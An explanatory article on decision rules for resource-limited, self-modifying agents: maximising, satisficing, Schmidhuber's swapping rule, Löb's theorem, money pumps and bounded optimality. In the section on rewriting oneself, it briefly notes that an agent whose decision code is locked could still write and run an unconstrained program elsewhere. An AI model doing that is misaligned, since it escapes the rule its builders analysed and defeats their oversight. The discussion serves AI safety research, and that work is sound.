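# Decision rules for resource-limited agents: maximising, satisficing and Schmidhuber's swapping rule

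## The problem of choosing a rule for an agent that can rewrite itself

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. An agent is anything that selects actions in light of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Its options are the actions it can take at the moment of choice, and a decision rule (or criterion of action) is the condition an option must meet before the agent carries it out. The textbook rule is to take the best option. A bounded, or resource-limited, agent needs another rule because it has too little time, memory or computing power to examine all its options.

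Finding a decision rule for a resource-limited agent is harder if the agent can also rewrite its own program, because a rewrite may replace the rule the agent used to approve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem this way in 2013, in section 8 of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

### Expected utility

To compare options, decision theorists give each possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. Few actions have only one possible outcome, so the theory rates an action by its expected utility: the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

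EU(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility.

The expected utility of an action depends on what the agent knows when it chooses. Suppose a program picks the route for a delivery van, and the utility of a trip is 100 minus its length in minutes. The motorway takes 30 minutes when it is clear and 90 in a traffic jam, and the program puts the chance of a jam at 20 per cent. The expected utility of the motorway is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58. The country road always takes 45 minutes, which gives 55, so the motorway is better. If a traffic bulletin raises the chance of a jam to 50 per cent, the expected utility of the motorway drops to 40 and the country road is better.

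To maximise, an agent goes through the available actions, works out what would happen after each, and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein's programme of work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, describes this procedure to show what it assumes. The procedure needs a list of the available actions and an account of what would happen if the agent did something that it will not in fact do. If the agent is a deterministic program, only one action will ever occur, and philosophers have no agreed way of describing the others. The van's program can ignore this difficulty, but it still has to find and evaluate its options in the time it has.

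The probabilities in the formula are also a problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner might know exactly how the machine works and still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the calculation is too long. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows the result. A resource-limited agent is nearly always in this reasoner's position, so even its figures for the options it has examined are estimates that more thinking could change.

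### Two reasons for giving up maximising

One reason not to choose maximising is that an agent with limited computing power can't compute the expected utility of every possible action. *Other-izing*, Yudkowsky's entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI alignment, makes this point.

Another reason is that the agent's builders may not want it to optimise that hard. The van's owner might be glad of a good route but appalled by the highest-scoring one, if it saves the last two minutes by crossing a school playground that nobody thought to include in the utility function. Arbital discusses this under "mild optimisation" and suggests that a replacement rule would also ideally have a setting for how strongly the agent optimises.

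Writers often treat the problem of ability and the builders' worry as one, but faster hardware eases the first and makes the second worse. Telling a program to find the best route it can by six o'clock respects its limits but does nothing to restrain it. Telling it to rank every possible route and take the middle one does restrain it, but the ranking takes as much work as maximising. Showing that a rule restrains an agent is therefore no evidence that a limited agent could run it.

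### Rewriting oneself as building a successor

A program that edits its own code becomes a different program. Before making the edit, it has to predict what will happen if the new code runs, and the answer depends little on whether that code runs on the same machine or another one. Work on self-modification therefore treats the rewritten version of an agent as its successor, meaning an agent that another agent builds.

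This treatment closes a loophole that remains when an agent is only prevented from editing its own rule. When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 paper on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), one reader suggested locking the agent's thinking and decision code and letting only its beliefs change. Such an agent could not damage its own rule by editing it, but it could still write a program and run it somewhere else. Arbital similarly warns that agents that do little rewriting of themselves may create machinery, internally or in their surroundings, that does not follow the rule their builders analysed.

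Some commenters on the announcement also argued about what counts as self-modification, since any agent that takes in information changes in some way. A pocket calculator stores the number a user types but still does arithmetic as before, which suggests a distinction between changing the contents of memory and changing the rules that operate on them. This distinction is hard to state formally, because a computer with fixed rules can simulate a machine whose rules change. For choosing a decision rule, though, the cases that matter are fairly clearly those in which the agent changes the rule itself or the goal it serves.

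The van's program could rewrite its utility function so that every trip scores a million, but this would be useless by its present utility function, because the parcels would arrive no sooner. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model changes to an agent's future utility function and to its future policy, which determines what it does next given what it has observed. They start from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that an agent will want its future self to share its goal, since the goal is more likely to be achieved if the future self keeps pursuing it. In their analysis, the argument holds only for an agent that foresees the effects of a rewrite and values them by its present utility function. From here on, we therefore assume that an agent judges a successor by the agent's own present utilities,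 just as it judges a road.

### The Vingean principle

A successor will make its own choices. A parent agent cannot evaluate a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation it might meet and rating the results. Soares and Fallenstein explain that if the parent could check all the successor's actions in advance, it could perform them itself, and the successor would not be smarter in any way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this observation the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed in 1993 how hard humans would find it to predict the behaviour of minds smarter than theirs. Under this principle, an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions.

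Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the standard example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers had little idea of its next move, but they could still be confident that it would win. As a chess program gets stronger, its programmers can be more confident that it will win but less confident about which moves it will make.

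A reader of that entry objected that a person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict every move. That is true given enough time, but the principle concerns what an agent can work out before it has to decide, so it holds only where time is short. An agent with unlimited time would not need a substitute for maximising, so the principle still holds for the agents that need one.

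The same reasoning applies even when the successor is not exceptionally intelligent. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* applies it to a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know in advance what it will think, but it would refuse to spend the minute if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing the game. Even ordinary deliberation therefore involves some trust in a later self whose conclusions the agent can't yet know.

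A parent can still have general knowledge about its successor, for instance that the successor will take no action unless it has first proved the action safe. In formal work, the successor's inputs, internal states and actions appear only inside phrases of the form "for every action that the successor might take", never individually. The usual mathematics of expected utility does not fit this pattern well, and MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, states that the framework fails to reflect the principle. The formula given earlier suggests why. When the action *a* is "build this successor", a parent that works out P(*o* | *a*) by tracing the successor's choices one by one is doing what the principle rules out.

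### Löb's theorem and the paper of 2013

General knowledge about a successor raises its own difficulty, which prompted the 2013 paper. A parent that reasons by formal proof would like to argue that its successor proves things in the same way as it does, that this way of proving things is sound, and hence that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem blocks this argument. It states that if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S. The system can therefore prove this guarantee only for statements that it proves anyway, so no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the resulting problem for self-rewriting agents the Löbian obstacle.

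Engineers mostly rely on tests, but Yudkowsky argued in his announcement for asking an agent for proofs about its successors, because it may rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the probability that the goal survives a hundred rewrites intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of this sort at every step. A proof from true axioms does not, because its conclusion is true however many rewrites came before. The axioms could still be false, but that risk does not grow with each rewrite.

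Yudkowsky conceded that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to a description of how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power. He said such a description is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who could not give even that would be confused about chess. One critic, commenting on the announcement, objected that there might be ten billion models of a self-improving AI about equally worthy of attention, so work on any one of them would very probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a definite formalism, even a wrong one, lets people say exactly what it cannot do. That is a fair defence of the paper as a starting point, but it does not establish that real systems will meet the difficulties in the form the paper gives them.

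### Consistency and stability

The "tiling" in the paper's title refers to an agent building a similar agent, which builds another, and so on, like tiles across a floor. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve a successor that uses the same rule. It is reflectively stable if the agent would approve only successors that use the same rule.

Both terms also apply to other properties of an agent, which is why the Alignment Forum's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as stable "in some regard". The usual example is an agent that wants only paperclips. It will ordinarily refuse any change to its code that would make it want something else, so its goal is reflectively stable even if its methods change. The Alignment Forum's glossary gives causal decision theory, which rates an action only by the effects it causes, as an example of a failure of consistency.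 An agent that follows this theory will approve a rewrite only if its successor would follow a different theory.

Reflective consistency and stability differ because an agent can approve of a successor without choosing it. An agent that would accept any successor is reflectively consistent, since it would accept a copy of itself, but it could lose its rule at the first rewrite. If an agent refuses every successor, it technically meets the definition of stability but never builds anything. The Alignment Forum calls stability the stronger condition, which is true as long as the agent approves of at least one successor.

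Stability matters in practice to anyone analysing the agent, because a result about how a rule behaves holds only while the agent keeps that rule. An agent with a consistent but unstable rule may replace it, and its builders' analysis would then no longer apply.

### The candidates

Section 8 of the 2013 paper applies these demands to agents with limited resources and considers three rules. Maximising means choosing an available option with the highest expected utility. Satisficing means accepting any option whose value reaches a set threshold, also called the aspiration level. The swapping rule comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The rule lets the program switch to a new one if switching now provably yields more expected utility than leaving the program as it is. Arbital discusses a general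 form of the swapping rule called meliorising, which means replacing the current plan or program whenever a new one has higher expected utility.

In the van's case, with the chance of a jam back at 20 per cent, a maximiser takes the motorway. A satisficer with a threshold of 50 takes whichever road it looks at first. A melioriser that initially plans to take the country road switches to the motorway once it works out that 58 is more than 55.

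Yudkowsky and Herreshoff adopted none of the three rules. In Yudkowsky's summary, "maximization is impossible, satisficing is too weak and Schmidhuber's swapping criterion is underspecified", and the paper's abstract leaves open how to find a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities. Arbital later used "other-izer" as a placeholder name for the missing rule and specified that it should make sense for a bounded agent and be at least reflectively consistent, preferably stable. In later work on tiling, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions in *Understanding Trust* under which agents that reason with probabilities keep their properties from one version to the next, but these agents choose by maximising expected utility.

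## The case for maximising, and why a limited agent cannot do it

An agent with time to examine all its options would have good reason to maximise expected utility, because any other pattern of preferences breaks at least one of four conditions that look like ordinary consistency. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed this in the 1940s. Their result does not account for the time needed to decide.

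### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that a theorist can start from utilities and probabilities and work out what an agent should prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences. According to History of Economic Thought's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, their 1944 work was influential mainly because it tried to base expected utility on axioms about preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with their probabilities. For example, taking the motorway gives the van an 80 per cent chance of a 30-minute trip and a 20 per cent chance of a 90-minute trip.

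Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the usual four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
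- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability *p* and C otherwise, for any C and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The proof builds this function by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. That *p* is the outcome's utility. If the van's program is indifferent between a trip that is sure to take 45 minutes and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of 30 minutes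 and a 25 per cent chance of 90, the 45-minute trip has a utility of 0.75.

Independence then lets the theorist replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without changing how much the agent likes the lottery. Every lottery then becomes a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the chance of the best is the probability-weighted average of the original outcomes' utilities. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best outcome. That chance is 0.8 for the motorway and 0.75 for the country road, which is the same ranking as the earlier 58 over 55, on a different scale.

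The theorem covers any agent whose choices fit the pattern, whether or not it calculates anything. But completeness is already hard for a limited agent to satisfy, because it requires a settled preference between any two lotteries, including pairs the agent has never had time to compare.

### The exploitation argument

The best-known reason for satisfying the axioms is that a trader can lead an agent that violates them to a sure loss through a series of trades the agent accepts, called a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a professor and a dean with three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because he values the extra prestige more than the $500 he gives up, but he prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more.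 He starts with A, and the dean charges him $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

A professor who knows what is coming can escape this version. He can see that once he holds B he will pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave him with A and less money. He prefers C to that, so he stops at C.

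Gustafsson shows that an agent who foresees the offers can still lose money if they come in a different order. Suppose the dean announces the whole plan in advance. The professor can pay $20 now and keep A for good. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B, and if he refuses that, C. If he refuses everything, he keeps A for free. The professor reasons backwards. At the last step he would take C over A, so at the second step he would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So he is now choosing between B and A less $20. If having A rather than B is worth more than $20 to him, he pays for a contract he could have kept for free.

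The professor's preferences are cyclic, which violates transitivity. Gustafsson also finds compelling money pumps against violations of completeness and independence, but only something close to a money pump against violations of continuity.

### Bales's objections

Omohundro and Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning to predict that a sufficiently advanced AI should behave as if it maximised expected utility. Its developers will work hard to make it competent, and being exploitable would make it less so. Bales argues that the prediction fails as it stands, partly because an agent can violate continuity without being exploitable. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and refuses to give up B for any gamble that carries a risk of C, however small. It will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same penny to remove a risk of 0.01 per cent. The agent lowers its risk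 of C each time it pays, so although its choices may look odd, nobody has led it to a sure loss.

Immunity to money pumps may also not be worth the effort. Many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies keep voting this way despite fierce competition, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit them. An exploiter would have to know the board's preferences and control the things it wants to trade. Someone determined to take its money could instead lie to it, which consistent preferences would not prevent. Bales suggests that the effort of satisfying the axioms might do more good elsewhere, for example in learning how the stock market works.

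Bales concludes that an agent may have reason not to build a successor with consistent preferences, even if it can. Suppose the agent's own preferences are circular, so that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C instead, it will pay to swap C for A, although its parent prefers C.

His last objection is that "maximises expected utility" can describe any behaviour if the utility function is free to vary. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back seems to have circular preferences, but an observer can say that this person valued the banana most at first, then the carrot, then the apple. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict what an unknown system will do. It matters much less for someone choosing a decision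 rule, because the builders of the van's program have written down its utility function, and maximising that function rules out most routes.

Bales thinks a weaker conclusion is defensible, namely that the risk of exploitation will push advanced systems towards approximating maximisers, especially in situations they are likely to meet. On this view, an agent should approximate maximising only as closely as the benefits justify the resources required.

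### Listing the options

Comparing every option takes very little computation when there are few of them. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes expected utility theory as working well when an agent can measure every option and report the best, but as intractable when the set of options is very large and has no structure to exploit. Suppose the van's depot holds 300 parcels, and a program must decide whether each one goes out today or tomorrow. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that scored a billion billion plans a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to score them all. Each extra parcel doubles the number of plans, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more parcels in the same time.

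The numbers grow even faster if the agent chooses a whole policy in advance. Suppose the van's program receives ten traffic reports, each either "clear" or "jammed", and then takes one of two roads. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible series of reports. A policy assigns a road to each series, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

The best option can be easy to find even among this many. If the value of sending one parcel today does not depend on what happens to the others, the program can be sure of finding the best plan by making 300 separate decisions. Similarly, if it can work out the better road for each series of reports separately, it can find the best policy with 1,024 comparisons. Finding the best option gets harder when the choices affect one another, as they do when the parcels have to share one van, or when the program has too little memory to store a separate instruction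 for each series of reports.

Camara (2021) shows in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that an agent that satisfies the expected utility axioms, and makes only choices a computer could make in reasonable time, behaves as if it used some form of choice bracketing (deciding some matters separately from others). He gives an equivalent result in his research statement, that maximising expected utility is intractable unless the utility function is strongly separable, which roughly means that it splits into parts the agent can deal with independently.

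Camara shows that a limited agent can be objectively better off using rules of thumb that look irrational to an outside observer, which reverses the exploitation argument. A depot that decides on each parcel separately may have consistent preferences and still load its van badly, while a rough packing method that violates the axioms somewhere might deliver more parcels. A limited agent can therefore lose more by being consistent than it would to an occasional money pump.

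Chess has structure, but not enough to make maximising feasible. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how to play perfectly by considering every move and reply to the end of the game, then working backwards to find which first moves force a win or a draw. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. He wrote that a machine checking a million lines of play a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This was a cautious estimate, since the arithmetic gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that present hardware is about 10⁸ times faster, which is too small an improvement to make a practical difference.

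Many lines of play lead to the same position, so a machine could instead store the correct move for each position. Shannon put the number of positions at about 10⁴³, which is far smaller than 10¹²⁰ but still too many to store. He contrasted chess with Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. A machine can therefore play Nim perfectly, without looking ahead, by leaving its opponent such a position whenever it can. Nobody knew a similar shortcut for chess, and Shannon thought there probably never would be one.

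### Scoring a single option

Even an agent with a short list of options may be unable to work out how good one of them is. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) points out that maximising can pose serious computational problems even for an agent that has already assigned a probability to every state of the world and a utility to every outcome.

The clearest results concern Bayesian networks, a standard way of storing probabilities. A Bayesian network links variables with arrows. In the van's network, arrows might run from "rain" and "roadworks" to "traffic jam". Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The tables are often small, but together they determine the probability of every combination of the variables' values. Inference means using the tables to calculate the probability of one thing given another,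 such as the chance of a jam given that it is raining.

Exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

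Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains the proof, which the computer scientist Gregory Cooper published in 1990. It uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some setting of those variables. This problem is in NP and is NP-hard. The formula is turned into a network by treating each of its variables as a fair coin toss and adding further variables that compute the "and", "or" and "not" steps. The probability that the last variable is true is then the share of all settings that satisfy the formula. If this probability is above zero, the formula has a solution, so anyone who could always compute it quickly could quickly solve any satisfiability problem.

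The result also applies to expected utility. If an agent values an event at 1 and its absence at 0, an action's expected utility is the probability of the event given the action. Scoring even a single action can therefore be as hard as inference.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even guaranteeing an estimate within a set margin of the true probability is NP-hard, whether the margin is a fixed amount or a fixed proportion. Methods that use random numbers cannot give a reliable guarantee either, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

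In 1997 the same two researchers found a large exception. According to Huggins, their fast randomised method gives good estimates as long as no variable depends too sharply on the variables that point to it. For example, roadworks that raise the chance of a traffic jam from 10 to 60 per cent multiply it by 6, which is small enough for the method to work. The method does not cover the "and" and "or" steps in Cooper's proof, because they move a probability from 0 to 1. An agent in a noisy world may therefore be able to score many of its options well. The exception probably helps least with successors, because each step of an ordinary program follows with certainty from the one before.

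### Choosing a successor that maximises

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised a difficulty of this kind in section 8 of the 2013 paper. When a maximiser builds another maximiser, the value of each possible successor depends on the best action that the successor will find. Let *s* be a possible successor and *h* a situation that it might meet. The parent has to find

maxₛ Σₕ P(*h* | *s*) × maxₐ EU(*a* | *h*, *s*),

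where the inner maximum runs over all the actions *a* open to successor *s* in situation *h*. The parent has to solve the successor's decision problem for every situation, do the same for every other successor it could build, and then compare the totals. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, which is the length of a very short program, although most of them would not run.

The Vingean principle rules out this kind of evaluation. If the van's program can plan only one trip at a time, it cannot calculate the exact expected utility of a replacement that plans a whole day's deliveries, so it needs some other way to assess the value of the inner maximum.

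The parent might be able to use general knowledge about the successor to prove that every action the successor takes will have an expected utility of at least 50. This may be enough for an agent that only wants a successor above some level. A maximiser must also know that no other program would do better. It would therefore have to establish an upper bound on the value of every program it has rejected, including those it has never examined.

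Realistic successors make the calculation harder. A successor with limited time will miss some of its best actions, so the inner maximum overstates what it will achieve, and the parent has to predict where the successor's search will stop. If the successor can build successors of its own, the value of its choice contains another maximum over programs, and so on for each later generation.

### Good play without a guarantee

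Defenders of maximising can reply that computers play excellent chess despite all this hardness. Shannon had already set perfect play aside as impractical and asked for a machine that could play skilfully, perhaps as well as a good human. He proposed a rough score for each position. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1. Each weak pawn takes off half a point, and each available move adds a tenth of a point. The machine looks a few moves ahead, assumes that its opponent will choose the replies that are worst for the machine, and picks the move that leads to the best score. In his small example White has three moves, which score +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first.

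According to *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, Alan Turing called the play of the best chess algorithm of Shannon's day "aimless". Deep Blue later beat the world champion without searching anywhere near 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Its victory is good evidence that an agent can choose very well in a problem it cannot solve. The evidence is limited, though, because chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on luck. The champion was also a limited agent, so the win doesn't show how close Deep Blue came to perfect play.

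NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the usual conjecture is right, no method gives the exact answer quickly for every network, but a particular method may still be quick for most of the networks an agent meets. NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so it does not apply to chess, which has a fixed size. In chess, the argument rests on the size of the search and the lack of a known shortcut. A limited agent therefore has no general guarantee of finding its best option, and Dagum and Luby's 1993 result means it has no general guarantee of scoring an option even approximately right. Neither result shows that it cannot find a good option.

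In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a person must be operating a famous chess-playing automaton, because a real machine would win every game and this one sometimes lost. There was a person inside, but Shannon called the argument a "non sequitur" because it assumes that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally.

The defender might therefore propose that a limited agent should maximise its estimate of expected utility over the options it has examined. Bales mentions a related remedy, which is to describe the world and the agent's actions coarsely enough that maximising becomes manageable, though the agent then misses some of what matters. Chess programs do something like this. But an agent that follows the defender's proposal can examine one option and stop, since that option is the best it has examined. The agent also needs a rule for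 which options to examine and how long to keep looking, and the definition of maximising does not supply one. One response, which is the idea behind bounded optimality, is to judge the whole program, including its search and its stopping point, by how well it does on the machine that has to run it.

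## Choosing the best program instead of the best action

An agent can still maximise if it takes into account the resources its own thinking uses. Some defenders of this idea apply it to each decision, so the agent keeps thinking only while the benefit outweighs the resources used. Others apply it to the agent's whole program, so the designer looks for the program that will do best on the agent's machine and the agent runs it.

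### Charging for thought

Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) begins with a puzzle that the statistician Leonard Savage posed in 1967. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π has to compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to a paradox.

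In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard he called Type II rationality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), quote his definition of it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality is ordinary maximising, which ignores those costs.

Suppose the van's program can run a traffic simulation that uses data it already has to establish whether the motorway is jammed. Without the simulation, its best option is the motorway, with an expected utility of 58. With it, the program takes the motorway when it is clear (80 per cent of cases), for a utility of 70, and the country road otherwise, for a utility of 55. The expected utility is then 67, before accounting for the time the simulation takes. Each minute of delay lowers utility by one point, so a Type II program runs the simulation if it takes less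 than nine minutes.

This calculation is easy because there is only one thing to think about, but a chess program has to choose which of a vast number of positions to examine before it moves. Under Good's standard, it should examine whichever positions lead it to the best move within the time limit. Russell and Subramanian object that working out which positions those are may take a huge amount of computation. Good suggested a fairly simple method for chess, but it was far from optimal, and they find it hard to see how a Type II agent could justify such a shortcut while it treats each decision separately. They propose judging the program that makes all the decisions.

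### The best program for a machine

Let *M* be a machine, **E** a set of environments it might face, with a probability *p*(*E*) for each, and U a utility function that rates the whole history of an environment. The value of a program *l* is the average utility of the histories it produces:

V(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ_E *p*(*E*) × U(history of *E* when *M* runs *l*).

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that *M* can run has a higher value. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz used the term in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian later gave it this precise definition.

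The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because the world keeps changing while the program thinks and the resulting history includes the delay. For example, a chess program that finds the perfect move after its time has run out has lost the game. The program also does not have to contain the utility function U or calculate expected utilities, since U describes what the designer wants.

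Only finitely many programs can fit in a machine's memory, so at least one of them must be the best. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess. Its memory holds 2²⁶ (about 67 million) bits, so the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Most of these programs cannot play legal chess, but at least one must have the highest expected score.

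The strongest argument for bounded optimality is that a machine can run its own best program, whereas maximising over actions can require something that no program on the machine can do.

### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian also wanted to show that a designer can sometimes find the best program and prove it is the best. Their example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The right bin scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and the machine can also send a letter to a reject bin. The machine must act before the next letter arrives, or it jams.

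The machine has several procedures for reading a postcode. Each has a running time *t* and a quality *q*, which is the expected score from following the procedure's recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has so far.

If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by a fixed amount *c*, the best program is the single procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*. Longer lists of procedures become useful when the deadline is uncertain.

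Suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure will finish before the letter arrives in only 30 per cent of cases, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The machine could instead run the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. It would use the first answer if the letter arrived between seconds 2 and 7, and the second answer after that, giving an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the 5-second procedure alone also gives 0.25, and no list of procedures does better.

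Adding a better procedure to the end of a list raises the list's value by the improvement in quality times the probability that the procedure finishes in time. The designer therefore does not have to score every list. For each procedure and each possible finishing time, an algorithm records the value of the best list that ends with that procedure at that time, and uses these records to build longer lists. With 40 procedures taking 1 to 40 seconds, there are about 1.1 × 10¹² lists in order of increasing quality, but the algorithm takes only about 1.3 million steps.

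Russell and Subramanian tested the method in a simulation with 40 neural networks as the procedures. They assumed that a network running for *t* seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59 per cent after one second and 93 per cent after three. They compared the best list with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One was to use the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters, and the other was to use one that finishes in time for 90 per cent of letters.

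The best list and the best single network both performed best when letters arrived about every 10 seconds. At that rate the list scored about 7 per cent more on the same hardware. The rule based on the average gap did far worse than the best single network once the gap exceeded five seconds. The 90 per cent rule did badly when letters came quickly but caught up when they came more slowly. In another test, the gaps became more variable while their average stayed at 20 seconds. This hardly affected the list, and its lead over the best single network grew.

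This proves optimality only among lists of the available procedures. A program that examined the handwriting and then chose a suitable network would not be on any of these lists, and it might sort the mail better.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian thought that strict bounded optimality might be too demanding to yield many general results. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Asymptotic bounded optimality makes a similar allowance. Let V*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* achieves on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*, and let *kM* be a machine *k* times faster or with *k* times the memory. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that

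V*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ V*(*l*′, *M*, *n*)

for every program *l*′ and every *n* greater than *n*₀. In other words, a big enough machine would let it match any rival's worst performance in all sufficiently complex environments. There is also a version that compares average performance.

This weaker standard lets a designer build one program for many deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing at first, runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times faster, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best list on the original machine takes 2 seconds to reach 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5. In the mail simulation, a program of this kind on a machine four times faster beat the best list at every arrival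 rate tested.

The program still needs a rule for when to stop. If there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces utility, the right stopping point depends on the size of that reduction, so Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level and let it stop once its answer reaches that level. The threshold is part of an optimal design, and someone has to calculate it.

The allowance for speed can also be too generous, because the definition puts no limit on *k*. A program that needs a machine a billion times faster to match other programs is no use to an agent with the original machine. Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with a program that meets the definition "unless *k* were enormous".

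### The same idea applied to people

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to human thought in what they call resource-rational analysis. They ask how a person with limited time and mental capacity should think, and use the answer to explain how people actually think. An essay on bounded optimality in the online magazine Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use.

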